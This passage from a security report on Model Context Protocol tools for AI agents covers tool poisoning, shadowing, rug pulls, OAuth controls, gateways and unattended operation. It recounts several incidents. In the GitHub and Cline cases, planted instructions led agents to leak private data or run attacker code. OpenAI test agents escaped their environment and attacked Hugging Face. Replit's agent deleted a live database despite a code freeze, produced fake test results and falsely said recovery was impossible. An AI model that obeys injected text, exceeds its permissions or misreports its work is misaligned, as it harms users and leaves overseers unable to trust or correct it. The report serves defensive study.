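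MCPTox also assumes that the user has connected a malicious server. Kraishan looked for such servers in the registry by scanning source code for hidden instructions in tool descriptions. He found none among 14,353 servers and puts the upper limit on their share at 0.027%. But the scanner could extract tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories, and the same calculation on those alone gives an upper limit of about 0.09%. The scanner would also miss disguised wording. Crude tool poisoning seems to be rare in the registry, but a targeted attack on one company wouldn't show up in such a count.

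Instructions can also arrive in a tool's results, which is ordinary indirect prompt injection and doesn't require a malicious server at all. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the server was GitHub's official one, and the attack went as follows:

1. A user connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to a GitHub account with one public code repository and several private ones.
2. The attacker filed a bug report in the public repository, as anyone can, with instructions in the text.
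3. The user asked the agent to look at the open bug reports. The server returned them accurately, including the malicious one.
4. The agent followed the instructions. It read the private repositories and published what it found as a proposed change to the public one, where the attacker could read it.

The published text included the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. The researchers staged the attack on their own demonstration account. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

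GitHub couldn't have fixed this by repairing its server, because the server worked as designed. The programmer Simon Willison points out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that this one server supplied the entire lethal trifecta. A help-desk server that reads tickets, opens customer records and posts replies would supply it too.

### Changes after approval

A company normally reviews a tool when it connects it, but the specification allows a server to change its tool list at any time after that. A server that supports change notices should send one to clients that have asked for them, but a malicious server can withhold it, and a notice doesn't oblige anyone to review the tool again. Security researchers call it a *rug pull* when a server works normally until people trust it and then becomes malicious. According to *MCP-38* (March 2026), a catalog of MCP threats, current clients don't alert users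 when a tool's definition changes.

The server's owner can also change the code without changing the description. If the server runs on the owner's computers, the company can't compare versions because it never has the code. Someone else could also change what the server does by stealing the owner's account or compromising a software library that the server uses.

Harmless changes to servers are common, which makes hostile ones harder to notice. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. In 40.6% of them, at least one change was silent, meaning that the description or the destination changed while the names and identifiers stayed the same. About nine in ten of these servers had a changed description. More seriously, 370 servers kept their name in the registry but moved to a different web host. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were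 routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client could distinguish them from a takeover.

Bharti found that only 11.9% of registry entries changed within 30 days and that three-quarters of the servers he could follow for long enough never changed. This is compatible with Kraishan's percentage, which leaves out servers with only one version. When those are included, about 21% of all servers in the registry changed in some way, close to the 19% that Bharti measured over 89 days. At the 30-day rate, a company connected to ten typical servers would see about one changed entry a month.

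The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so neither study could observe the descriptions that models read. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) did compare tools across versions and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1% by the latest version. Version numbers may not reveal a change in behavior. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical requests to tools on 16 servers over several weeks, and the answers from seven tools changed even though every server still reported the same version. At least one of those changes was expected, because the tool reported current conditions.

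A company could review every change, but almost all would be improvements, corrections or new features, so reviewers would soon approve them out of habit, as people do with confirmation prompts.

### How one server influences another's tools

A second experiment by Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. In the description of the second tool, the attacker had written that all emails had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named someone else. It never had to call the malicious server's tool, so a user who checked which tools had run would have found only the trusted one.

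This is called *tool shadowing*. The trusted server accepted the request because it was correctly formed and came from an authorized client. At the support company, a hostile translation tool could redirect messages from the company's own email tool in the same way, and they would leave through an account the company trusts.

When *n* servers share a context window, each can influence how the agent uses the other *n* − 1. This gives *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, and the order matters because the courier influencing the billing tool is a different danger from the reverse. Some attacks involve three servers, where one supplies the instructions, another the private data, and a third a way to send the data out. There are *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) ways to assign these roles.

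| Servers | Ordered pairs | Ordered triples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 60 |
| 10 | 90 | 720 |
| 20 | 380 | 6,840 |

Going from five servers to ten multiplies the number of pairs by 4.5, but it doesn't make an attack 4.5 times as likely. If each server independently has a 1% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious roughly doubles, from 4.9% to 9.6%. A malicious server can also interfere with nine others instead of four. The expected number of pairs in which a malicious server could influence another is 0.01 × *n*(*n* − 1), which rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The pair count therefore reflects both the chance of an attack and its possible reach.

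Some pairs are more dangerous than others, but the count treats them all the same. A currency converter, for example, can't do much damage however badly someone misleads the agent. If only two of ten servers can carry hostile text, and three others can issue refunds or open private records, just six of the 90 pairs pose much risk. A company would learn more from a list of those six than from the total.

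The count also leaves out attacks that need only one server, such as the GitHub attack, and attacks in which hostile text gets the agent to misuse the host's own tools, such as a command line or the agent's memory. It treats a server with one tool the same as a server with fifty. The formula applies only to servers that share a context. Ten servers split between two agents, five each, make 40 pairs, or 20 for each agent, provided that neither agent passes hostile text to the other in its reports.

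### Malicious code and ordinary flaws

An MCP server can also do harm without misleading the model. In September 2025, someone published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. It let AI agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service that had no involvement in the package. The first 15 versions worked properly, but version 1.0.16 sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The security company Koi discovered this and found that the change took a single line of code. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, confirms the version and the method.

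A support agent using this package would have leaked every reply it sent, along with the customer's name and address. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented the leak, because the server sent each email as requested and did the copying itself.

It is unclear how many emails the package stole. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 a day from about 300 organizations, based on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that a fifth were in active use. Koi sells protection against such packages, so it has an interest in a large estimate. Paubox, an email company, gives 1,643 downloads in total. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17. The package was therefore available for only two days before the malicious version appeared, although Koi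 describes it as a trusted part of its users' daily work. The theft itself is well documented, and removing the package from npm didn't remove it from computers that already had it.

Honest developers can also introduce vulnerabilities by mistake. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) checked 119 public vulnerability records and confirmed 24 as flaws in MCP software, most of them rated High or Critical. Two common types are *command injection*, in which a server passes an input to the computer's command line without checking it, and *path traversal*, in which a crafted file name gives access to files outside the intended folder. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers.

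Both types are decades old, but an agent gives attackers a new way to exploit them. Suppose the courier's tracking tool has a command injection flaw, and only the support company's agent can connect to it. An attacker could submit a ticket containing a malicious "parcel number", which the agent would pass to the server.

A malicious server can also attack the host. *MCPSecBench* (2025) recreated a known flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects AI applications to remote servers. The flaw let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer.

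Three 2026 surveys examined how common such weaknesses are. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found live servers through security search engines and checked whether they required credentials. Padilla, in *Exposed by Design*, sent test requests to live servers in July. Kraishan scanned source code.

| Survey | Servers | Main findings |
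|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.6% had no authentication |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | 68 reportable vulnerabilities; 91.8% didn't use OAuth |
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 servers | 11.1% had a high-severity finding, or about 7.6% after correction for false alarms |

Some of the servers counted in the 91.8% may still have restricted access, because a server without OAuth can require a fixed key. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 29% of servers required one. They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in how each handled logins.

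Raw scanner results can be very unreliable. Kraishan checked 294 of his scanner's findings by hand, and only 56% were real. Of the 42 command injection findings he checked, only 7 were real, which cut the estimated share of affected servers from 1.06% to 0.18%. After correction, the most common weakness was being open to the network without proper protection, which affected 6.8% of servers. This is much lower than the 40.6% Zhou and colleagues found, mainly because Kraishan counted all kinds of registered servers, including those meant to run on a user's own machine, while Zhou and colleagues counted only servers already reachable from the internet.

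Most of the unprotected servers that Zhou and colleagues opened were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer-management system, meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could read more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses, without having to fool an agent. The support company would build this kind of server for Version B.

Padilla's findings from July 2026 include flaws that could expose databases or let an outsider use the server to reach a cloud provider's internal systems. Padilla found and reported these flaws as a researcher, and none of the surveys measured how often criminals exploit them. Nineteen of his 68 reports were public when he wrote, and the rest were under embargo, so outsiders can't yet check most of them.

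Popularity is a poor guide to a server's safety. Kraishan found no overall correlation between a server's stars and its weaknesses, although the most popular tenth did somewhat better than the rest. A history of silent changes was more informative, as servers with one had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Careless maintenance probably leads to both.

### What is specific to MCP

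Much of this would happen without MCP. A malicious email library could have copied messages as postmark-mcp did, and attackers have used the same trick in ordinary software packages for years. The GitHub attack would work through any connector that let an agent read public bug reports and private code. Willison says the danger arises whenever an agent combines untrusted input with tools that can act for the user. Other plugin systems for language models also put tool descriptions into the prompt, so they are vulnerable to tool poisoning and shadowing.

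MCP increases these exposures by making connections easy to add. One of its design principles is that servers should be extremely easy to build, and a company can add a stranger's server without writing any code. The server's owner writes the tool description and can change it later. If the support company had built its own connection to the courier, its programmers would have written that description, and the courier couldn't have changed it. The registry is also young, and Kraishan notes that it largely lacks protections that older package libraries acquired over a decade, such as signed releases and automated malware checks.

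The protocol lets servers label their tools, for instance as read-only. Because a malicious server can label a dangerous tool as harmless, the maintainers decided to treat every label as a hint that clients should distrust by default (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The host therefore needs another way to find out whether a tool is safe.

But a common protocol also makes the problem easier to study and control. Kraishan could examine thousands of servers with one scanner because they describe their tools in a similar way. In Version B, every tool list and call passes through the host's clients in the same format, so the company can inspect them all at one point, whereas ten custom connections might need ten separate checks. The July 2026 revision helps by putting each tool's name where intermediary software can read it easily. A check at that point could catch a poisoned description or a redirected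 email, but it would have missed postmark-mcp, which added the hidden copy after the agent's request had passed through.

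## Controls on external tool protocols

The MCP specification of July 28, 2026 has detailed rules about which clients may call a server and with what credentials, but few about what the server may send back. A company therefore has to add its own controls on server responses.

### Logging in to an MCP server

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, as did the previous revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A server with no login can comply with the specification, so the 40.6% of live remote servers that Zhou and colleagues found without authentication weren't necessarily violating it. The login procedure applies only to servers that clients reach over the web. A server on the host's own computer takes its credentials from that computer's settings.

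If the courier's server does require a login, the client gets access like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses and replies with the address of a document that names its authorization server. It should also list the scopes that the request needs.
2. The client looks up the authorization server, identifies itself and creates a one-time secret.
3. The client opens a browser page where a member of staff logs in and approves the access.
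4. The authorization server sends a code back to the client through the browser.
5. The client exchanges the code and the secret for an access token.
6. The client attaches the token to every request it sends to the courier.

The one-time secret is part of a technique called PKCE. Someone who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret. A client must stop if the authorization server doesn't support PKCE.

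A server can ask for more scopes later. For example, if the token allows only parcel tracking and the agent tries to redirect a parcel, the server can refuse and name the missing scope. The client then requests a new token that covers the old scopes and the new one. The official Model Context Protocol security guide recommends starting with low-risk read permissions and adding others in this way, which makes a stolen token less useful. But the agent's permissions tend to grow as it tries new actions, and a client that gets no list of scopes at the start requests every scope the server advertises. In Version B, nobody is present to approve new scopes. A client acting on its own behalf may request the extra scope or give up, and giving up is safer for an agent that strangers can influence.

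### Tokens for one named server

Suppose the courier's server and the company's billing server both accepted any token from the same authorization server. The courier, or someone who had broken into its systems, could use the token that the support agent sent to the courier at the billing server too.

An OAuth extension, RFC 8707, prevents this by letting the client name the server it wants a token for. MCP clients must include the name in their requests, and every MCP server must reject tokens meant for another server. The billing server would then reject the courier's token. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the protection depends on the authorization server supporting the extension. It also doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen token at the server it was issued for. Short token lifetimes would limit that damage, but the specification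 only recommends them.

The specification also forbids *token passthrough*, in which an MCP server forwards the client's token to another service. Suppose the company's help-desk server needs data from the customer database. If it forwarded the agent's token, the database's logs might attribute the request to the wrong program. If the database accepted such tokens, anyone holding one could also query it directly and bypass the help-desk server's rate limits and checks. The help-desk server must instead use a separate token for the database, which it could get through a token exchange like the refund agent's.

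In *Why MCP security is different*, Schneider points out that a tool request doesn't inherently identify the user who started it. A server therefore can't apply an individual user's limits if it requires no login or if a company reaches it through a shared account.

### The attack on a proxy

An *MCP proxy* is an MCP server that connects AI applications to someone else's service, such as online file storage. The storage service knows the proxy by a single permanent ID, whichever application is using it. If the proxy also lets new applications register automatically, an attacker can exploit it as follows:

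1. An employee connects her usual AI application through the proxy. The storage service asks for her consent and leaves a cookie in her browser to record that she approved the proxy's ID.
2. The attacker registers an application with the proxy and gives an address he controls as the place to send login codes.
3. He sends the employee a link that starts a login for his application.
4. She clicks the link. The storage service receives a request with the proxy's ID, finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
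5. The proxy completes the login and sends a code to the attacker's address.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and uses the proxy to open the employee's files.

The proxy is a confused deputy, because it uses the employee's consent to one application on behalf of another. PKCE doesn't help, since the attacker started the login and knows the secret. The attack doesn't involve a language model, so a model that resisted every prompt injection wouldn't prevent it.

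The proxy can prevent this by getting consent separately for each application. It must keep a list of the applications each user has approved and show its own consent page before it contacts the storage service. The page must name the application, list the permissions it requests and show where the code will go. The proxy must set the cookie that lets the login continue only after the user approves. Otherwise, an attacker can craft a link that bypasses the page.

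The employee at least gets a chance to refuse. She can still give the attacker access if she approves requests without reading them, especially if the attacker's application has a convincing name.

### Checking issuers and clients

An MCP client may use several authorization servers, such as one for the courier and another for email. In a *mix-up attack*, an attacker who runs one of these servers tricks the client into sending it an authorization code issued by a legitimate server. PKCE doesn't prevent this either, because the client sends its PKCE secret along with the code.

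Under the July revision, the client must record which authorization server it expects before it opens the browser. If the response names a different server, the client must not send the authorization code anywhere. Authorization servers should include their names in the response but don't yet have to. If the name is missing and the server hasn't advertised that it includes one, the client continues without the check. The maintainers expect to make the name mandatory in a later revision.

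The revision also changes how clients identify themselves. Under the older method, *dynamic client registration*, a client submits its details to the authorization server and receives an ID. Anyone can register, which is how the attacker gets into the proxy in the example above. The maintainers have deprecated this method but won't remove it from the Model Context Protocol before July 28, 2027, and proxies that still support it remain open to the attack.

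The replacement is a *client ID metadata document*. In Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the client's ID is a web address, and the document at that address lists the client's name and the places where it can receive codes. The authorization server fetches the document, checks that the ID inside matches the document's address, and rejects any login that would send the code to a place the document doesn't list.

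The document shows that the client's developer controls a particular web domain. According to a proposal published by Model Context Protocol, a server can therefore accept clients it has never dealt with, or restrict access to domains it trusts. But a dishonest developer can also control a domain, and the method is weaker for desktop applications, which usually receive the authorization code at a local address on the user's computer. A malicious program on the same computer can use the real application's ID and listen at a local address for the code, and the consent page would show the real application's name. The authorization server must also show where the code is going, but few users could tell from the word "localhost" which program is listening.

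*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) emphasizes that these are established OAuth practices. That is a point in their favor, but developers still have to implement them correctly, and every OAuth server that Zhou and colleagues tested before this revision had a login flaw.

### Requests without sessions

In the previous revision, a server could give a client a session ID to attach to its later requests. Someone who stole the ID might be able to take over the session. The July revision removes sessions from the protocol, so each request is independent and includes its own token if the server requires authorization.

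Some servers still have to keep information between requests. Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that they issue a *handle*, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back in later calls. The handle is then in the context window, where a planted instruction could get the model to reveal or replace it. Servers must not treat a handle as proof of identity, and they should reject one that belongs to a different user.

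That check may not protect customers of the support company. Suppose the courier's server issues a handle for each parcel return, and a customer writes someone else's handle in a ticket. Version B connects through the company's account, so the courier treats both handles as belonging to the same user. The support company has to check that the return belongs to the person who opened the ticket.

The revision also allows a server to prompt the user only while the server is handling a request from the client, though the prompt can still be misleading.

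### Why a valid login doesn't make text safe

None of these rules covers the meaning of the text that a server returns. In the GitHub attack by Invariant Labs, the hostile bug report would have reached the model even if every token had been valid for the right server.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), an industry group's white paper, cites a demonstration closer to the support agent's case. Researchers placed instructions in a support ticket. A coding application with direct access to a Supabase database through an MCP server read the ticket and could then expose private tables. The white paper attributes the exposure to excessive tools and permissions. An access token with fewer permissions would have reduced the damage, but the application would still have read the instructions.

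### Approved servers and pinned descriptions

A company can keep an allowlist of approved servers and have its AI applications refuse all others. This prevents employees from connecting a server that nobody has reviewed or one whose name imitates a real product's. The official public registry can't serve as the allowlist because anyone can add a server to it.

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends choosing maintained servers, reviewing their code and listing approved ones in an internal registry. Companies should also record which versions they run and scan their networks for unapproved servers. An allowlist doesn't protect against an approved server that later turns malicious. The first 15 versions of postmark-mcp, for example, worked properly, so a reviewer could reasonably have approved it before it turned malicious. An allowlist also doesn't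 stop a good server from delivering a stranger's hostile text.

*Pinning* catches some changes made to a tool after approval. When staff approve a server, the company's software stores a hash of each tool's full definition, including its name, description and inputs. It recomputes the hash whenever it fetches the tool list. If even one character has changed, it hides the tool from the model until someone reviews the change. The hash should cover the inputs as well as the description because the Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can add hidden inputs or malicious default values.

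The NSA describes a demonstrated attack that pinning could have stopped. Researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that also had access to WhatsApp. The server's instructions were harmless when the user installed it but changed after its second use, and the agent then disclosed the user's WhatsApp messages. Schneider notes that with a local server, the user has to install an update before its instructions can change, but few people check what changed.

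For local servers, a company can also pin the package version. Staying on version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would have prevented the theft, but staying on an old version can mean missing security fixes.

Pinning a tool's description doesn't reveal changes to a remote server's code or hostile text in the tool's results. If a reviewer misses a malicious instruction in the original description, pinning preserves it. Most changes to descriptions will be harmless, but reviewers can check them quickly if the software highlights the changed words.

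Google's Agent2Agent protocol, introduced in 2025, connects agents to other agents. Each agent publishes an *agent card* that lists its skills, web address and login requirements. The publisher can sign the card with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the holder of the private key signed the card and that nobody has altered it since.

A signature would let the client detect whether someone had tampered with a card on its way there. It doesn't prove that the agent has the skills listed or that its instructions are harmless, because a malicious publisher can sign a malicious card. The publisher can also sign a new card after gaining people's trust, so a company would still want to pin the version it reviewed. The signature doesn't cover the messages the agent sends later.

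### Restricting what a server can reach

Unless its access is restricted, a translation tool that runs as a local server could read an employee's private files. The Model Context Protocol guide recommends running local servers in a sandbox with minimal access to files and the network. An application that offers one-click installation must also show the user the full command and get approval before running it.

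A sandbox limits the damage from malicious code and from flaws such as command injection, but it can't prevent a server from misusing access it needs to function. An email server, for instance, has to read the emails it sends. A company also can't sandbox a remote server on someone else's computers, and a sandbox doesn't filter the text a server returns to the model.

Limits on outgoing traffic can help prevent data theft. The NSA recommends a filtering proxy that allows connections only to specific addresses, or software that looks for sensitive data leaving the company. The proxy could, for example, stop a calculator tool from sending login keys to an unknown server.

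But an address filter might not have stopped postmark-mcp. If the package added the extra recipient to an email and sent it through Postmark, the filter would have had only a normal connection to Postmark to check. EchoLeak exploited a similar weakness by sending data through an approved Microsoft service. To catch such cases, the filter would have to inspect the recipients and contents of messages as well as the address of the service.

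Traffic limits also protect the login process. An MCP server supplies several of the web addresses that a client visits while logging in. A malicious server can point these at the company's internal systems, including the service that gives cloud programs their credentials. A proxy that blocks internal addresses would stop the client from reaching them.

### Gateways and scanners

A *gateway* is software that sits between AI applications and MCP servers and checks the requests that pass through it. It can enforce the allowlist, compare tool definitions with the pinned versions, limit the number of calls and block certain tools.

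The July revision makes this easier because every request over the web must now name the tool in a header, a label outside the main message. A gateway can block "issue_refund" without reading the rest. Servers must reject a request if the header and the message disagree, so a client can't disguise a refund as a lookup. The tool's name doesn't include the amount or the recipient, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, tools can now place selected inputs in headers too. A gateway could then use the amount in the header to enforce a $200 refund limit. If the amount isn't there, the gateway has to read the full message.

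Calls to a local server may never pass through a gateway on the company's network, since they can stay on one computer. The gateway also can't monitor what a remote server does with a request after receiving it. It can scan the results for planted instructions, but attackers can evade that scan, as they can other classifiers. NSA advises treating every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even when the company has vetted the tool. NSA also describes security proxies designed for MCP as limited and still maturing, and recommends caution when they handle sensitive data.

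*Scanners* check servers for weaknesses or malicious descriptions before a company connects them. The NSA names four but gives no detection rates. In Kraishan's survey, his scanner raised many false alarms and couldn't extract tool definitions from most of the code repositories. A clean result may therefore mean that the scanner couldn't find the text it needed to check.

Even an accurate scanner would produce mostly false alarms if malicious descriptions are as rare as Kraishan's survey suggests. Suppose nine servers in 10,000 are malicious, which is his upper estimate for the code his scanner could read. A scanner that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would flag about eight malicious servers and 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. A company reviewing ten servers might accept that false alarm rate, because it would expect less than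 one false alarm, but reviewers of a whole registry would have hundreds to work through.

There is more evidence about how many servers have logins than about how well gateways and scanners stop attacks. A useful test would send the same poisoned tool descriptions and results through several gateways and count the attacks and legitimate calls each one blocks. It should also include attackers who adapt their wording.

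### Confirming important calls

A person can confirm calls that move money, delete data or send private information outside the company. This can prevent harm even if every earlier control has failed. The July revision lets a server pause during a call and ask, for example, whether the user wants to delete three files. The client then repeats the request with the answer attached.

When a server asks for confirmation, it can't verify from the answer that a person gave it, and an unattended agent's host software could be set to approve automatically. A malicious server can also skip the request. The company should therefore decide in its own software which calls need approval. The approval screen has to show the exact recipient, amount and data, because the simplified window in Cursor hid the stolen key from the person approving the call. Confirmation also comes too late if the server has already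 received private data in an earlier call that nobody considered important.

### Official guidance and the 2026 revision

A Coalition for Secure AI white paper, announced on January 27 in OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), groups nearly 40 threats into 12 categories and matches each category with controls. It classifies seven threats as specific to MCP, eight as known problems that take a different form in MCP, and 19 as conventional security threats. A company can therefore handle many of these threats with the teams and tools it already uses for other software.

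The white paper also warns against building tools with excessive permissions and relying on the model to use them safely. For example, a refund tool should enforce its own limit, because a planted instruction could cause the model to request a larger refund.

The white paper covers the 2025 versions of MCP, so parts of it are out of date. imolloy's *Update MCP Security Whitepaper for 2026-07-28* lists the changes it needs, including new guidance on sessions, issuer checks, request headers and cached tool lists. The white paper's advice on protecting session IDs still applies to older servers, but servers that have adopted the new revision should follow the rules for handles instead.

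NSA (2026) criticizes the protocol for leaving developers to link each session to a user's identity. The agency released this guidance on May 20, the day before the maintainers finalized the release candidate for the July revision. The July revision removed sessions, but several of the agency's other criticisms still apply. Authorization is still optional, short token lifetimes are still only recommended, and a trusted server can still change its tools without anyone's approval.

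Companies also remain responsible for their own audit records. The NSA advises logging every tool call with its exact inputs, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. The July revision deprecates MCP's built-in logging feature in favor of general monitoring software.

The agency's advice to separate tools by the sensitivity of their data is particularly useful because it doesn't depend on recognizing an attack. The support company could connect the courier and translation servers to one agent and the billing and customer-record servers to another. If ordinary software allowed only fixed fields, such as a delivery date, to pass from the first agent to the second, a poisoned tool description from the courier would never reach the agent that can issue refunds.

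## Operation without a person watching

Some controls on MCP tools, such as confirming a payment, need a person to respond, and nobody watches Version B of the support agent. Any fault, whether it began with an attack or a mistake, continues until someone notices it and stops the agent.

### Degrees of supervision

A company can choose how closely people supervise an agent, and can choose differently for each kind of action.

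| Supervision | What a person does | If the support agent starts paying wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Checks every action before it happens | The reviewer can refuse the first one |
| Approval of consequential actions | Checks only actions such as refunds and deletions | The reviewer can refuse the first one |
| Ability to interrupt | Watches the agent work and can stop it | A few go out before the person reacts |
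| Review afterwards | Reads logs or samples of finished work | Every refund since the last review has gone out |
| None | Nothing | Refunds continue until somebody notices the missing money |

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend combining live monitoring during a task, approval at decision points, and an audit afterwards. AIVSS's Autonomy factor doesn't distinguish between the last three rows.

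Supervision can also weaken without anyone deciding to reduce it. If an agent keeps running after the employee who watches it goes home, the same deployment may have live supervision during the day and only a later review of what it does at night.

### Who starts the agent

An unattended agent needs a *trigger*, a condition that starts it. Some agents run on a schedule, for example at 2 a.m. every night. An attacker can't change the schedule but can leave hostile text where the agent will read it on its next run. If nobody removes the text, it can affect every later run too.

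Other agents start in response to an event, such as an incoming email or bug report, so anyone who can cause the event can start the agent. Version B starts whenever a customer opens a ticket, so a stranger decides when and how often it runs. An attacker could wait until the start of a holiday weekend, when the staff would take longest to respond. Even if the company required a verified account, the account's owner could choose the time.

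### The rate of actions and the time to discovery

For a fault that does a similar amount of harm each time, the total harm is roughly:

actions per hour × hours until discovery × harm per action

Suppose Version B takes 20 actions an hour, and a fault that affects every action begins at 10 p.m. If staff discover the fault at 8 a.m., it has affected 200 actions. If it begins at 6 p.m. on a Friday and they discover it at 8 a.m. on Monday, it has affected 1,240. Ten copies with the same fault would multiply either number by ten. If staff checked every hour, a single copy could take at most 20 faulty actions before they found the problem.

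This calculation assumes that staff stop the agent as soon as they discover the fault. It doesn't apply when one action does nearly all the damage, such as deleting a database. Discovering the deletion after one hour instead of ten may not reduce the damage much, so the company has to prevent the deletion or be able to undo it.

### Cline: a bug report that could start an agent

Cline is an AI coding tool. On December 21, 2025, its developers added an agent to sort the bug reports in its public GitHub repository. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, explains how an attacker could exploit it:

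1. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening a bug report. The agent could run commands, so a planted instruction in the report's title could get it to run the attacker's code.
2. The agent couldn't change Cline's source code. But it shared a cache, a store of temporary files, with the software that built Cline's nightly releases.
3. The attacker's code could put altered files in the cache, and the release software would load them.
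4. The release software had access to the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline, which the attacker could then steal.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness privately on January 1, 2026, but Cline didn't address the report. According to a timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the attacker was opening test reports in the repository by January 31. Khan published his findings on February 9, and Cline's developers removed the agent within 30 minutes.

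They also tried to revoke the publishing credentials but deleted the wrong token for npm, which distributes Cline's command-line tool. They believed they had succeeded because npm's management page showed no active tokens. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the remaining token to publish an unauthorized version. Cline replaced that version and revoked the token about eight hours later.

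The damage was small. The unauthorized version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users hadn't asked for, and Cline found no malicious code or stolen user data. Rizwan describes how an attacker could reach the credentials but doesn't trace the actual theft. The AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* records that an unknown person reportedly used that route.

Slow responses prolonged the exposure more than the difficulty of the repair did. The agent ran for 50 days, and Cline had a report explaining the danger for 39 of them. The stolen token still worked for eight days after the agent was gone. Cline has since replaced its permanent npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular build. Its staff now test whether an old credential still works before they treat it as revoked.

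### Hugging Face: twelve days before attribution

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the dates:

- **July 8:** The main part of the attack began. It peaked between July 11 and 13.
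- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **July 17:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.
- **July 19:** An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity.
- **July 20:** OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI identified its agents as the source 12 days after the main attack began and a week after the peak ended. Its monitoring hadn't alerted the researchers running the test. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack itself, two days after detecting it.

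Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13 (Fortune, 2026), or nearly 150 an hour over five full days. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 49 hours to read them all. Most of the actions failed, so the count overstates the damage, but an agent that can keep trying can do harm even with a low success rate.

The incident shows that a company with large resources and expert staff can fail for days to notice what its agents are doing. The agents were experimental and lacked the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products, so the incident isn't evidence of how often ordinary deployments go wrong.

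### Replit: a deleted database

In July 2025, the investor and entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service that builds software with an AI agent. Nobody attacked the agent, and Lemkin had told it repeatedly not to make changes during a *code freeze*, a period when nobody may alter the software. According to AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*, the agent deleted a live database anyway. It also reportedly produced fake data and false test results.

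Lemkin discovered the deletion on the ninth day of his trial, Tom's Hardware reports. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually, according to Fortune (2025). If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. A company investigating a fault overnight or the next morning should check its own logs and backups before asking the agent what happened.

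Lemkin was actively using the agent, so the deployment wasn't entirely unattended. But the agent could run the deletion without his approval, and the freeze existed only as an instruction to the model. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its tools for restoring data, and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. With the databases separated, the same mistake during development should destroy only test data.

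### Approval fatigue

Some security rules depend on human supervision. The Rule of Two, for example, calls for it when an agent combines certain risky features. But requiring a person to approve every action may make supervision less effective, because people pay less attention to prompts that they nearly always approve, a problem known as *approval fatigue*.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, which suggests that they review whole plans more carefully than individual commands.

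Anthropic tested attention more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. While each tester did coding work in a test environment, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer who handles 20 actions an hour would reach 50 prompts in two and a half hours.

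The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. The result may also have little bearing on Version A's reviewer, whose job is to read draft replies. But it is strong evidence against counting a click on "approve" as a reliable safeguard.

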